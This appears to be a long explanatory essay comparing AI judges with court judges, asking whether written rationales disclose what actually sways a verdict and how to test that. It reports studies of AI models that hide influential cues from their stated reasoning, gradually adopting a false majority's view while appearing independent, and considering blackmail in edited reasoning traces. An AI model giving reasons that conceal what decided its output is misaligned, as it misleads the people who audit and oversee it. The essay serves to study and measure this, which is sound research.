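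On stories, the judges rarely mentioned the labels but were still biased by them. Gemma's shift for dates was 31 points, only slightly smaller than on factual answers, while its acknowledgment rate fell from 46% to zero. Across all labels and models, the shift averaged about 23 points on stories and 18 on factual answers, while the acknowledgment rate averaged 2% on stories and 10% on factual answers. An AI judge that discloses a bias on one task may therefore not disclose the same bias on another. This may be because being up to date is a respectable reason to prefer a factual answer but an odd reason to prefer a story. Court judges likewise leave out influences that don't belong in a proper opinion.

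Education labels had some of the largest effects. Swapping "educated" and "uneducated" moved Qwen's story verdicts by 74 points, and 13% of its rationales mentioned education. Every model favored older authors when judging stories, but none of their rationales mentioned age. Gender labels had little effect, shifting verdicts by −6 to 4 points, and no rationale mentioned gender.

Judges consistently favored answers labeled as written by experts, followed by those labeled as coming from humans, language models and unknown sources. When GPT-4o judged factual answers, swapping the labels "expert" and "unknown" made a difference of 18 points, while swapping "human" and "unknown" made a difference of 7. Earlier research found that AI judges often favor their own writing when nothing indicates who wrote it. A model can therefore prefer machine-written text and still mark an answer down when it is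 labeled as machine-written.

Marioriyad and colleagues also conclude that models with downloadable weights mention labels in their rationales more often than closed commercial models do. The evidence comes mostly from Gemma and Qwen, since Llama, which also has downloadable weights, never mentioned dates.

### Labels as evidence, and reasons that come too late

An AI judge can have good reason to use a label. If experts' answers are better than those of unknown authors 70% of the time, and the judge can't tell from the text which of two answers is better, choosing the expert's answer will be right 70% of the time. A date can help in the same way when the question is about tax rules or medicine. The researchers' prompt also didn't tell the models to ignore the labels, and a model could reasonably treat a sentence in its instructions as information to use.

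This defense is strongest where the AI judge can't check an answer for itself. It is weaker for short stories, where everything that makes one better is in the text. In either case, it defends only the verdict. An AI judge that prefers an answer because an expert supposedly wrote it, but credits the answer's clarity, gives a misleading account of a sensible choice. If the label is good evidence, only the rationale needs fixing. If the label is worthless, a more candid rationale isn't enough, because the AI judge would still be relying on the label.

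The prompt in these experiments asks for the verdict first, so the results only show whether AI judges disclose what swayed them. A judge that writes its rationale first could do better or worse. The models are also old, from 2024 and 2025, although newer ones can share their weaknesses.

### Five small models and an ambiguous score

In a third set of label experiments, Tapwal and colleagues gave 1,000 pairs of summaries to five small open models. For most tests, the same language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so they were nearly equal in quality. Two people checked 100 of the pairs, and one judged 94 to be ties while the other judged 92 to be.

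The AI judges saw each pair under several conditions. In the blind condition, the summaries had no labels. In the "true" condition, summary 1 was labeled as written by a language model and summary 2 as written by a traditional program. The flipped condition reversed these labels, and the placebo condition used official-looking badges that carried no information. The table shows how often each model chose summary 1 when asked for a verdict and a short explanation.

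| AI judge | Blind | True | Flipped | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 100% | 80% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 86% | 76% | 68% |
| Mistral 7B | 55% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 46% | 75% | 75% | 23% |
| Zephyr 7B | 51% | 100% | 100% | 92% |

The models could have declared a tie, but none did in this format. Without labels, they split their choices about evenly. Adding labels changed those choices substantially, but which summary had which label mattered much less. If a model preferred summaries with the language-model label, flipping the labels should have moved its choices to summary 2. Yet Mistral, Qwen and Zephyr chose summary 1 equally often under both labelings, so their verdict shift rate would be zero. It would be 20 points for Gemma and 10 for Llama. Perhaps any label makes these models favor the summary listed first, although Tapwal and colleagues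 report that they randomized the order.

Their main measure obscures this pattern. It compares each condition with the blind one and divides the movement toward the favored label by all the movement that occurred:

anchoring score = movement toward the favored label ÷ total movement

Llama's choices moved 39 points toward summary 1 in the true condition and nowhere else, for a score of 1.00. A move of a tenth of a point would have produced the same score. In another test, Qwen judged the summaries under a stricter procedure that makes it collect quotations before scoring. Its choices moved 1.0 point toward the favored label and 0.3 points away from it, for a score of 1.0 ÷ 1.3, or 0.77. That score reflects only about ten verdicts in a thousand, even though it looks like strong anchoring.

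A low score can be equally misleading. In the flipped condition, the favored label is on summary 2, so movement toward summary 1 counts as away from the label. All five models score about zero in this condition, even though their choices moved by 26 to 49 points. In a separate breakdown of the same condition, the movement is 21 to 25 points, which is hard to reconcile with the published counts.

In another test, the AI judge chose a summary with the labels flipped and was then told the true labels. It changed its verdict in 76% to 85% of cases. Tapwal and colleagues attribute this to the labels, but Mistral chose summary 1 every time under both labelings and still changed its verdict 76% of the time after the correction. A simpler explanation is that these models often abandon an answer when told that some earlier information was wrong.

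The paper also reports that rationales changed substantially when the labels did, even where the verdict stayed the same. To measure this, the researchers convert each rationale into a list of numbers called an embedding, which represents its meaning, and compare the directions of two embeddings. The cosine is 1 if the directions are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Their formula for drift is

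drift = (1 − cosine) ÷ 2

The paper reports an average drift of 0.75 to 0.81, which corresponds to cosines of −0.50 to −0.62 (1 − 2 × drift), so the two rationales would have to point in largely opposite directions. That is implausible for two short explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries, which should share most of their vocabulary and subject matter. In the paper's tests with padded or more confident wording, drift is only 0.08 to 0.28, which implies much more ordinary cosines of 0.44 to 0.84. One guess is that the larger figures are the cosines themselves, reported without conversion. In that case, drift would be about 0.1 and the rationales fairly stable. Until someone checks the calculation, the figures are not good evidence that labels cause AI judges to rewrite their explanations.

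These experiments add some evidence that irrelevant labels can affect small models' verdicts on nearly equal texts. They add little evidence about whether the models admit this influence, because they measure how similar the rationales are rather than whether they mention the labels.

### Models that ignored sympathy

Language models have done much better at ignoring a cue that appears to influence court judges. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o the war crimes appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had given to US federal judges. GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on the precedent and not on whether the defendant was sympathetic. Law students had shown a similar pattern, and the court judges the opposite one. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model decide more like the court judges, but none worked.

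They later gave GPT-5 the car accident case from Klerman and Spamann's experiment, and it applied the law correctly every time. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, describes the AI models as completely consistent in this case, while court judges reached inconsistent outcomes and sometimes made legal or factual errors. This is a difference in how consistently they followed the law, not in how much sympathy swayed them, since Klerman and Spamann found no evidence that sympathy affected the court judges in that case either. What counts as an error is also debatable, because a court judge who departs from the expected result under a flexible standard may be using the discretion it allows.

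These results make it unlikely that language models copy every human weakness. The real appeal may have been in GPT-4o's training data, but a memorized outcome wouldn't have changed with the precedent.

GPT-4o ignored the defendant's character in the war crimes appeal, but swapping two dates moved its verdicts on factual answers by 30 points. Resisting one cue therefore doesn't show that a model resists others. The type of task probably matters. The appeal depends on one legal question, which the precedent answers. When a model chooses between two decent explanations of a scientific fact, no rule settles the choice, so a label can change it.

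Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 simplified criminal cases with the incriminating and exonerating evidence in different orders. The order clearly affected GPT-4o's judgments of guilt and had a smaller effect on GPT-5.2's. Asking for a provisional judgment partway through also affected the judgments. Better prompts did not reliably remove either effect. Testing GPT-4o only for sympathy would have missed the effect of evidence order.

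The same cue can also matter on one task and not on another. Gender labels barely moved the verdicts in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, but *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which tested seven models on three decision tasks, found that gender and race influenced hiring decisions without appearing in the models' written reasoning. Its automated method uses a language model to suggest factors that might influence a decision, changes each factor in the input, and uses statistical tests to identify the ones that affect decisions. It discards any factor that the models openly mention in their reasoning. Besides gender and race, it found unmentioned effects of Spanish fluency, English proficiency and formal writing, which earlier manual studies had not looked for. Some of these could be relevant to a job, so an unmentioned influence isn't necessarily unfair.

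Posner and Saran's result also doesn't show whether GPT-4o discloses what sways it. The court judges' silence about the defendant was informative because the defendant had influenced them. GPT-4o had no such influence to disclose, so its silence was accurate, but it could still conceal a cue that did affect it. Language models produce plausible legal arguments, but Posner says in the lecture that "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations" for what they decide.

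### Verdicts that change on their own

An AI judge sometimes changes its verdict when it judges the same input again. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges that decide whether another AI has completed a task on a computer. When the same model judged the same recording again, 6% to 9% of its verdicts changed. The judges ran at a temperature of 0.7, which makes a model choose its words with some randomness. The label experiments of Marioriyad and of Tapwal used a temperature of 0, where a model always writes its most likely next word, so their verdicts should change less between runs. The tasks are also very different, so the *OSReward* figures are only a rough guide to those experiments.

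Even noise of this size couldn't explain the largest label effects. Suppose 8 verdicts in 100 change at random, each equally likely to move toward either label. The net shift would have a standard deviation of √8, or about 2.8 points, and would usually fall within 6 points of zero. All the gender results are within that range. GPT-4o's 7-point shift for "human" against "unknown" is barely outside it, while shifts of 30 or 71 points are far outside it.

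Noise is a greater problem for anyone who wants to know what decided a particular verdict. If a label changes 30 verdicts in 100 and chance changes another 8, about one changed verdict in five has nothing to do with the label. In those cases, an AI judge would be right not to mention the label. Repeated runs would help to separate the label's effect from chance, but the published label experiments ran each version once.

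*OSReward* also tests recent models as judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In its recordings, an AI agent describes its thoughts and actions alongside screenshots. Changing the screenshots that the AI judge saw altered only 5% to 7% of verdicts, about as many as changed when the judge was rerun on the same input. Removing the agent's written account altered 22.7%. The most common error for every AI judge in the study was to accept an incomplete task as finished, often because the agent had said it was. On a set of 284 difficult recordings, the most accurate model was right 69.7% of the time, no better than calling every task a failure.

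An agent's claim of success is somewhat like a label, since both are statements about quality that may be false. It is a less clean test because the agent's written account also contains useful facts about what it did. Sun and colleagues tested the judges' verdicts but not whether their rationales disclosed what influenced them, so the results don't show how often a rationale cites the screenshots when the agent's account decided the verdict.

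### AI judges that reason before they choose

Some research suggests AI judges are harder to sway when they reason before giving a verdict. Jayarao and colleagues tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model with several distracting cues, such as a claim that most people prefer one answer. For every cue except length, average consistency was between 91% and 94% with reasoning on, compared with 83% to 91% with it off. Extra length reduced consistency more, but reasoning still raised it from 74% to 83%.

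The remaining inconsistency, 6% to 9% for most cues, is the same size as the rerun noise in *OSReward*. Some of it could be the same kind of noise, so it is hard to say how much influence the cues still had.

False claims about majority opinion can sway larger reasoning models too. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) falsely told models that most people favored the wrong answer. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell sharply on comparisons based on human preferences. Reasoning models did better on factual questions, where they could work out the answer and reject the majority's. Models in the legal cases likewise resisted irrelevant information when there was a definite answer to find.

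In the reasoning the paper examines, DeepSeek-R1 typically begins by assessing the answers. It then mentions that the majority disagrees and gradually changes its criteria until they support the majority's choice, while "maintaining an illusion of independent judgment". A count of mentions would record this as acknowledgment, even though the reasoning leaves out that the new criteria came from the cue.

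Much more research on disclosure comes from hint experiments, in which models answer questions instead of judging answers. In 2023, Miles Turpin and co-workers showed that when they biased a model toward an answer, it wrote step-by-step reasoning that justified the answer without revealing the bias. In 2025, Yanda Chen and co-workers at Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length. They asked each question with and without a hint that pointed to an answer, and checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint when the model followed it. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often didn't mention what had influenced them, and disclosed it as little as 25% of the time for some types of hint.

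This measures disclosure better than the cue acknowledgment rate does, because it counts only the answers that the hint seems to have changed. In the earlier example, where a label decides 30 pairs in 100, an AI judge that mentions the label in exactly those pairs would have a cue acknowledgment rate of 30% but would score 100% by this method. A judge that mentions it only in 30 other pairs would score zero.

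More recent experiments examine a model's private reasoning separately from its visible answer. In *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B mentioned hints in 93.0% of its reasoning traces and in none of its answers. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the figures were 97.8% and 5.3%. If AI judges behave similarly, the rationale a developer saves with a verdict could omit a cue that the discarded reasoning trace discussed, and an auditor would learn far more from the trace.

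The high disclosure rates for reasoning traces may not carry over to AI judges. A hint that gives away the answer is easier to notice than a date at the end of a prompt, and a model has to deal with the hint if it conflicts with the model's own calculation. *Lie to Me* also found that models disclosed hints based on social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking rules, and a label such as "expert" seems closer to social pressure.

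Researchers also disagree about what counts as disclosure. *Lie to Me* used two automated methods to decide whether reasoning had acknowledged a hint, which gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. For hints that appealed to a user's opinion, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. In the label experiments, *The Silent Judge* counts a mention only if the rationale gives the label as a reason for the verdict, while *The Judge Who Never Admits* counts any explicit reference. The stricter definition would not change GPT-4o's zero for dates, but it could greatly reduce Qwen's 57%.

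## Does having to write reasons change what a court judge decides?

Having to write reasons may improve a court judge's decision even when the published opinion leaves out what influenced the judge. Suppose a judge dislikes a defendant, starts writing an opinion against him, finds that the argument doesn't hold up and rules in his favor. The finished opinion won't mention the dislike, but writing it kept the judge from ruling against the defendant because of it.

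Writing reasons can change a judge's decision only if the judge writes them while the result is still open. Liu (2016) points out in *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* that the judges in Spamann and Klöhn's war crimes experiment gave their reasons after reaching a verdict and couldn't revise it. Liu's experiments, which include an early version of the 2018 study on reason writing, test what happens when Chinese judges write their reasons before deciding.

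### Writing before or after the verdict

In one experiment, 81 judges from Zhejiang Province decided a case about a poor man who hit another man with his motorcycle while rushing his wife to the hospital to give birth. The victim spent 56 days in the hospital. The law required the rider to pay for the victim's lost income, even though the rider couldn't easily afford it. Some judges wrote their reasons on one web page and decided on the next, while the others decided first and wrote their reasons afterward.

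Of the 37 judges who wrote their reasons before deciding, 24 (65%) ordered full compensation, compared with 14 of the 44 (32%) who decided first. The gap is 33 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 21 points. Both groups wrote reasons, so the difference comes from whether they wrote or decided first.

This result is hard to reconcile with the view that judges always choose a verdict first and then find reasons for it, because the order of writing shouldn't matter in that case. It also doesn't fit well with the view that judges always reason their way to a verdict, because those who decided first should have worked through the same reasons in their heads. The judges who wrote first followed the rule more often, but their decisions weren't necessarily better, because some people would think it fairer to reduce the payment.

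### A robbery victim who had taken a bribe

In Liu's main experiment, 145 judges considered a case in which three men robbed a woman in her car and fled on a motorcycle. She chased them to recover her money and knocked them down, and one of them died. The judges had to decide whether she had acted in legitimate self-defense or had gone too far and was guilty of manslaughter. To make her dislikeable, Liu told half of them that she was a government official and that the stolen money was a bribe she had solicited that day, which a separate trial would deal with.

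The judges followed one of three procedures. Some went straight to the decision. Others first wrote down reasons that could justify each verdict. A third group had to wait at least one minute on a page with instructions to reread the case and think carefully. The table shows the average sentences in years.

| Procedure | Judges | Bribe mentioned | No bribe mentioned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct decision | 51 | 2.04 | 0.74 | 1.30 |
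| Reasons first | 46 | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Forced delay | 41 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.33 |

The bribe clearly affected the judges who decided directly. In the other two groups, the gap was about a quarter as large and not statistically significant. This difference in significance doesn't establish that the gaps differ, because those two groups may have been too small to show a significant gap. Comparing the gaps with each other is a better test. Writing reduced the gap by 0.96 years, with a standard error of 0.53, so the 95% range runs from a reduction of two years to a slight increase. The estimate for the delay is about the same size and slightly less certain.

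The bribe may also have some relevance. A judge could argue that a person recovering a bribe has a weaker claim to be defending her property. If so, some of the extra severity in the direct group may have had a legal basis.

To check whether writing reasons simply reduces every difference between cases, Liu gave the same judges a theft case in which some defendants had a previous conviction, a lawful reason for a longer sentence. The previous conviction added about a year under all three procedures, which suggests that it doesn't, but the estimate is imprecise. Writing changed the effect of the conviction by an estimated −0.04 years, with a standard error of 0.50, so the result doesn't rule out a reduction as large as the one in the self-defense case.

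### Time to think, or reasons?

The delay result raises the possibility that writing reasons reduces the bias only because it takes time. Judges who decided directly took 206 seconds on average, those who had to wait took 284, and those who wrote reasons took 322. An extra minute or so of thought may reduce the bias about as much as writing does.

The benefit may also come from thinking through reasons, which both procedures encourage. Judges who had to wait could have composed reasons in their heads. Those who wrote had to argue for both verdicts, unlike a judge writing an opinion for the winning side. Liu cites an experiment in which car experts were less swayed by a suggested price after they discussed arguments against it, so considering the other side could explain much of the benefit.

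More time doesn't always help judges follow the law. In one experiment described in Engel's (2022) survey, *Judicial Decision-Making*, time pressure made law students more likely to apply the law straightforwardly, though less confident in their decisions. Another of Liu's experiments suggests that a legal frame of mind can affect decisions even when judges give no reasons for the verdict. Judges who first had to define a difficult legal term unrelated to their case made decisions that Liu classes as less impulsive. The effect on verdicts fell just short of statistical significance, and psychologists have often failed to reproduce effects of this kind.

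In the 2018 article, Liu reports an experiment on delegating the writing, as judges in many courts do when they leave drafts to law clerks. Delegation strengthened the bias. This fits the view that writing disciplines the writer, but a judge who delegates the writing also has less cause to spend time on the case. The experiment therefore can't show whether the bias grew because judges didn't write the reasons themselves or because they spent less time on the case.

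None of these experiments tests causal influence in the strict sense, because Liu varied whether and when judges wrote but not what they wrote. Testing whether the reasons themselves matter would require changing their content while keeping the time and effort spent writing the same.

### Party labels and strict rules

Writing reasons may also work against some biases and not others. Chen and Libgober (2023), in *Do Administrative Procedures Fix Cognitive Biases?*, tested it on a nationally representative sample of Americans who made simplified policy decisions. US agencies must explain their regulations and, for major ones, also weigh costs against benefits in numbers. The researchers tried both requirements, separately and together, against three biases:

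- **Gain–loss framing:** people choose differently when someone describes the same outcome as a gain or as a loss.
- **Scope insensitivity:** people pay too little attention to how large a policy's costs and benefits are.
- **Partisan reasoning:** people favor a policy because their own party proposed it.

Giving reasons significantly reduced scope insensitivity but had almost no effect on partisan reasoning. Cost-benefit analysis reduced people's support for policies from their own party, but it substantially reduced the framing effect only when people also gave reasons. Framing effects and partisan reasoning persisted under every procedure.

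Chen and Libgober suggest that a procedure works only if it disrupts the mental process behind a bias. On their account, giving reasons helps against quick emotional reactions, but cost-benefit analysis is better against biases that distort how people evaluate evidence. This would reconcile their results with Liu's, since dislike of a corrupt official is an emotional reaction. It would also mean that writing opinions does little to reduce the influence of judges' politics, which is the influence political scientists have documented most thoroughly. But their participants were ordinary citizens doing a short task, so the results are only a rough guide to judges. The improvement from cost-benefit analysis also seemed to come from attempting it rather than from doing it correctly, another hint that effort can matter more than content.

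Having to give reasons could also affect how strictly people apply a rule when no bias is involved. Suppose a court must reject late appeals, and a lawyer files one an hour late because of a car crash. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, call cases like this "hard" because the rule and fairness favor different outcomes. They ran four preregistered experiments on whether giving reasons changes people's willingness to depart from the rule. They also tested how precedents carry over between hard and easy cases, for example whether an earlier exception for a sympathetic party leads people to bend the rule for someone without a good excuse.

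In a later study of language models, *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) found that requiring reasons had little effect on the models "in contrast to humans", which implies that requiring reasons did change what people decided. The contrast doesn't show whether people became stricter or more lenient. Katz and Zamir describe their 2025 experiments as the first on this question, but Liu's motorcycle case had already pitted a legal rule against sympathy, and writing reasons before deciding made judges in that case stricter.

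### Opinions that "won't write"

Judges have long reported that writing can change their minds. Patricia Wald, a federal appeals judge in Washington, wrote in *The Rhetoric of Results and the Results of Rhetoric* (1995) that it is "not so unusual" for a judge to change the planned reasoning or result partway through a draft because "it just won't write". Liu quotes another federal appeals judge, Richard Posner, who thought that arguments that seem sound in the head can look "half-baked" on paper, partly because writers start to imagine how readers will react.

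In the one experiment where Liu tested the effect of an audience, some of the 54 judges learned that law students would discuss their decisions anonymously. This made no detectable difference, but students reading anonymous decisions are a weak substitute for colleagues and higher courts.

Wald doesn't say how often the result changes rather than just the reasoning. A judge whose first draft "wouldn't write" may keep the outcome and replace a weak argument with a better one, which is consistent with choosing the verdict first and finding reasons afterward. These are also judges' accounts of their own thinking, and like Hutcheson's account of his hunches, they may be sincere but wrong.

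If writing does correct results, most appeals don't get that benefit. In the year to September 1994, federal appeals courts issued 7,019 published opinions and 20,114 unpublished ones. Wald describes the unpublished ones as brief, mostly drafted by law clerks, and usually finished within hours or days, whereas published opinions can take weeks or months. Courts are supposed to use unpublished opinions only for easy cases, but when a bar committee applied the Washington court's own criteria, it questioned the decision not to publish in 40% of the cases it reviewed.

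Comparing results in cases with and without a full opinion wouldn't isolate the effect of writing, because judges choose which cases get one. Some make that choice strategically. Wald had seen judges accept a result they disliked as long as it stayed unpublished and set no precedent.

### Why justices change their votes

Historians can compare the votes that Supreme Court justices cast at conference, before drafting begins, with their published votes. *Vote Fluidity on the Hughes Court* (2016) found that justices often changed sides in major cases in the 1934 to 1936 terms. They switched after drafting could begin, but drafting may not have caused the changes.

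Justices may instead have switched their votes out of courtesy. Some on the Hughes Court had accepted a norm that those who lost the conference vote should go along with the majority. A justice following that norm would switch regardless of the opinion's reasoning.

A conference vote may also be insincere. The Chief Justice assigns the opinion only when he is in the majority, so he has a reason to vote with the likely winners. *Passing and Strategic Voting on the U.S. Supreme Court* (2005) describes Chief Justice Warren Burger as notorious for voting strategically at conference. If a chief justice votes this way and later returns to his real position, his recorded vote switches even though he never changed his mind. Published votes can be strategic too. Parameswaran and Cameron describe a case in which Justice Kennedy thought a confession wasn't coerced but voted as if it were, in order to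 influence the Court's rule on whether a conviction can survive the use of a coerced confession.

In *Strategic Policy Considerations and Voting Fluidity on the Burger Court*, Maltzman and Wahlbeck (1996) treat vote changes between 1969 and 1985 as particularly clear evidence that justices act strategically. They test influences including policy goals, institutional pressures and uncertainty about the issues. Of these, uncertainty leaves the most room for writing to change a justice's mind, since an unsure justice may learn something from a draft.

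*Bargaining Power in the Supreme Court* (Lax and Rader, 2015) offers better evidence that drafts matter. It found that who writes the majority opinion strongly affects which justices leave the majority. If justices switched only out of courtesy, the choice of writer should make little difference. But chief justices tend to assign important cases to ideological allies, so the kind of case may explain some of the apparent effect.

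A draft opinion can change a judge's vote without changing the judge's mind about who should win. Appeals judges also bargain over the grounds of a decision, and Wald says a judge who would otherwise dissent may accept a result they dislike if the opinion avoids a doctrine they oppose. The written reasons then influence the vote but don't show why the judge agreed.

Counting vote switches can also understate the effect of writing. An experienced judge may foresee at conference that one result will be hard to justify and so vote for the other. In that case the duty to write determined the vote, but no switch appears in the records.

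### How the evidence shifts before the verdict

The shifting ratings in Holyoak and Simon's experiments help to explain why the timing of written reasons could matter. Simon attributes the shifts to people seeking coherence. Engel describes the process as a loop in which people form a provisional interpretation from the evidence, reinterpret the evidence in light of it, and continue until they have a coherent story that meets the standard of proof. They can become partisan this way while believing they are impartial.

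A simplified model with invented numbers shows how the loop works. A judge rates the credibility of an eyewitness at 50 out of 100 and that of the defendant's alibi at 54. The judge's lean toward guilt is the eyewitness's score minus the alibi's, or −4. In each round, the judge adds half the lean to the eyewitness's score and subtracts it from the alibi's. In a second version of the case, dislike of the defendant adds 12 to the lean, but only in round 1.

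| | Without dislike: eyewitness / alibi | With dislike: eyewitness / alibi |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 / 54 | 50 / 54 |
| After round 1 | 48 / 56 | 54 / 50 |
| After round 2 | 44 / 60 | 56 / 48 |
| After round 3 | 36 / 68 | 60 / 44 |
| After round 4 | 20 / 84 | 68 / 36 |

Because of the dislike, the judge convicts instead of acquitting, and sincerely finds the eyewitness more credible than the alibi. That belief supports the verdict, so an opinion citing the eyewitness would give a real reason but omit the dislike that changed the verdict. This is the third causal picture, in which the reasons and the verdict shape each other.

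Suppose that while writing, the judge notices that something partly blocked the eyewitness's view and takes 20 points off the eyewitness's score. If this happens after round 1, the eyewitness drops to 34 against the alibi's 50, so the judge acquits. If it happens after round 4, the eyewitness still leads 48 to 36 and the conviction stands. The discovery changes the verdict only if the judge makes it early enough, which would explain why Liu's judges decided differently when they wrote first.

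The effect of writing reasons may depend on what judges write as well as when they write it. In the self-defense case, arguing for both verdicts lowered judges' average confidence in their decision from 72% to 64%. In the theft case, judges who wrote first had to justify the sentence they were about to give, and their confidence was 76%, compared with 70% for those who decided directly. Liu argues that the results differed because only the self-defense case set emotion against the law. But the writing tasks also differed, and the coherence account predicts this pattern because arguing for both sides interrupts the loop, while defending one side reinforces it.

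## Does changing an AI judge's rationale change its verdict?

Liu's experiments varied whether and when court judges wrote their reasons, but not the content of those reasons. A court judge given a finished draft arguing for one side would know that someone else had written it, and couldn't forget the case and decide it again with a different draft. AI judges don't have these limits because they keep no memory between requests. A researcher can take the rationale that an AI judge wrote when answer B had an "expert" label, paste it into the same case without the label, and have the AI judge write only the verdict. The input doesn't show that the rationale came from another run.

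### Total, direct and indirect effects

In the kettle example, the verdict followed the rationale every time. A real label could also affect the verdict by a route that bypasses the text. Pasting rationales from one version of a case into the other measures how much of the effect takes each route. Let p(x, r) be the chance that the AI judge picks answer B. Here x is 1 if the prompt shows the label on B and 0 if it doesn't, while r is 1 if the AI judge wrote the rationale with the label in view and 0 if it wrote the rationale without it. Then

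total effect = p(1, 1) − p(0, 0)

direct effect = p(1, 0) − p(0, 0)

indirect effect = p(0, 1) − p(0, 0)

To measure the total effect, the researcher compares the verdicts from two ordinary runs, one with the label and one without. For the direct effect, the researcher adds the label but pastes in the rationale from the run without it, so the label can't affect the verdict through the rationale. For the indirect effect, the researcher leaves the label out but pastes in the rationale from the run that had it, so the label can affect the verdict only through the rationale.

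The following numbers are invented. An AI judge compares 1,000 pairs of answers under all four combinations, and the table shows how often it picks B.

| | Rationale written without the label | Rationale written with the label |
|---|---|---|
| No label in the prompt | 40% | 68% |
| Expert label on B | 46% | 75% |

The total effect is 75 − 40 = 35 points, the direct effect is 46 − 40 = 6 points, and the indirect effect is 68 − 40 = 28 points. The direct and indirect effects add up to 34 rather than 35 because the label has a slightly larger direct effect (75 − 68 = 7 points) when the rationale favors B.

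Now suppose that none of the rationales mention the label. The cue acknowledgment rate is then zero, even though four-fifths of the label's effect passes through the rationale. As in the kettle example, the rationale strongly affects the verdict but reveals nothing about the label.

An indirect effect is also harder to notice than a direct one, because when the label changes the verdict by changing the rationale, the rationale and the verdict agree. If the label mostly affected the verdict directly, the AI judge would often praise A and then choose B, and anyone who compared the rationale with the verdict would see the mismatch.

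A large indirect effect doesn't show that the reasons in a rationale changed the verdict, because many rationales name the winner before they end. If the pasted rationale closes with "B is therefore the better answer", the AI judge may simply copy that conclusion into its verdict. A researcher can test for this by cutting each rationale just before it first names a winner. If the indirect effect disappears, it came from the named winner and not from the reasons. The size of the indirect effect also doesn't show when the AI judge settled on a verdict, since an earlier leaning may have shaped the rationale.

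### Removing, cutting, replacing and rewording

Removing the rationale altogether is the weakest test. If the verdict stays the same, the rationale may have had no effect on it, or the AI judge may have reached the same verdict through a shorter process. If the verdict changes, the missing reasons may not be the cause, because removing the text also changes the internal states the model passes through and the amount of step-by-step computation. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) separates these two factors from the meaning of the written reasoning. It cites experiments in which meaningless filler preserved much of the benefit of written reasoning on some tasks, so a fairer comparison would replace the rationale with filler of the same length.

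Cutting a rationale short gives more detail, because it shows roughly where the verdict becomes settled. *LIFT* (2025) gives a formula for this test, which Tamera Lanham and co-workers proposed in 2023. Adapted to an AI judge, the score for sentence i is

log p(verdict | case, full rationale) − log p(verdict | case, sentences before i)

Suppose an AI judge has a 95% chance of choosing B after its full rationale, 90% after the first three sentences and 55% after the first one. Cutting from the fourth sentence onward gives a score of ln(0.95/0.90), or about 0.05, so the end of the rationale hardly affects the verdict. Cutting from the second sentence onward gives ln(0.95/0.55), or about 0.55. Most of the rise from 55% to 95% therefore happens in sentences two and three.

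*CRoS* (2026) points out that cutting part of a rationale also removes information, which makes the score hard to interpret. If a rationale is so vague that the verdict is almost a guess, the verdict may change wherever the rationale is cut, which can make the rationale look influential.

Replacing the rationale with one that argues for the other side is a stronger test. Wang argues that a convincing case for written reasoning would have to change the reasoning's meaning while holding the amount of computation fixed. Using a replacement of similar length comes close to meeting that condition. If the verdict changes to match the replacement, the rationale's content has a causal influence on the verdict. *RFEval* (2026) defines causal influence similarly, by inserting reasoning that argues for something else and checking whether the output changes.

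But an AI judge shouldn't always follow the replacement rationale. If the rationale falsely claims that A contains an arithmetic error, a careful judge would say so and still pick A. *RFEval* allows for this with a separate consistency test, which checks whether a model that changes its position identifies the premise or step it is rejecting.

The test is clearest when the reasons imply a definite verdict. In *Breaking the Chain* (2026), models fill in a structured intermediate result, and a fixed rule determines the decision from it. For an AI judge, this could be a scoresheet that gives A 7 points and B 9, with a rule that the higher total wins. An AI judge that picks B may have chosen B first and then filled in scores to match. To check, the researcher changes A's total to 10 and asks for the verdict again. An AI judge that relies on the scoresheet will now pick A, while one that had already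 chosen B will probably stay with B. The same edit could show whether the criteria scores that Feuer and colleagues studied produced the verdicts.

Every replacement test needs a control in which the researcher rewords the rationale without changing its meaning. AI judges change some verdicts even when they see the same input again, and they may change more when the wording differs. For example, if a rationale for the other side changes 60% of verdicts and a paraphrase changes 8%, most of the effect comes from the meaning, but if the paraphrase changes 50%, the test mostly measures sensitivity to wording.

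Pasting text into a model's reasoning can give misleading results. *Thought Branches* (2025) edited the reasoning of models that were deciding whether to blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Inserting sentences written by hand, by other models or by the same model in other contexts had almost no effect. Having the model rewrite the sentence itself at the same point had much larger effects, and for some targets it eliminated the behavior. The inserted sentences often clashed with the surrounding text, and the models ignored or soon overrode them. An AI judge whose verdict doesn't change when it is given a handwritten rationale may therefore still depend on its own.

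The opposite error can happen when the AI judge has to give its verdict immediately after the pasted rationale. The judge may have been able to spot a flaw in the rationale, but it has no room to write an objection. A verdict that follows the rationale may therefore show only that the judge had no chance to dispute it.

Swapping rationales between two versions of one case avoids many of these problems. The same model wrote both rationales about the same two answers, so a swapped rationale should read naturally unless it mentions a label that the new prompt lacks. Rationales that don't mention the label matter most for disclosure, and they don't have this problem.

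### AI judges with reasoning switched off

Most of the evidence on AI judges comes from experiments that remove the judge's reasoning, because this is easy to do. Researchers usually switch off a model's "thinking mode", in which it writes private reasoning before its visible output. These experiments therefore test the private reasoning, not the short rationale that a developer might save with the verdict.

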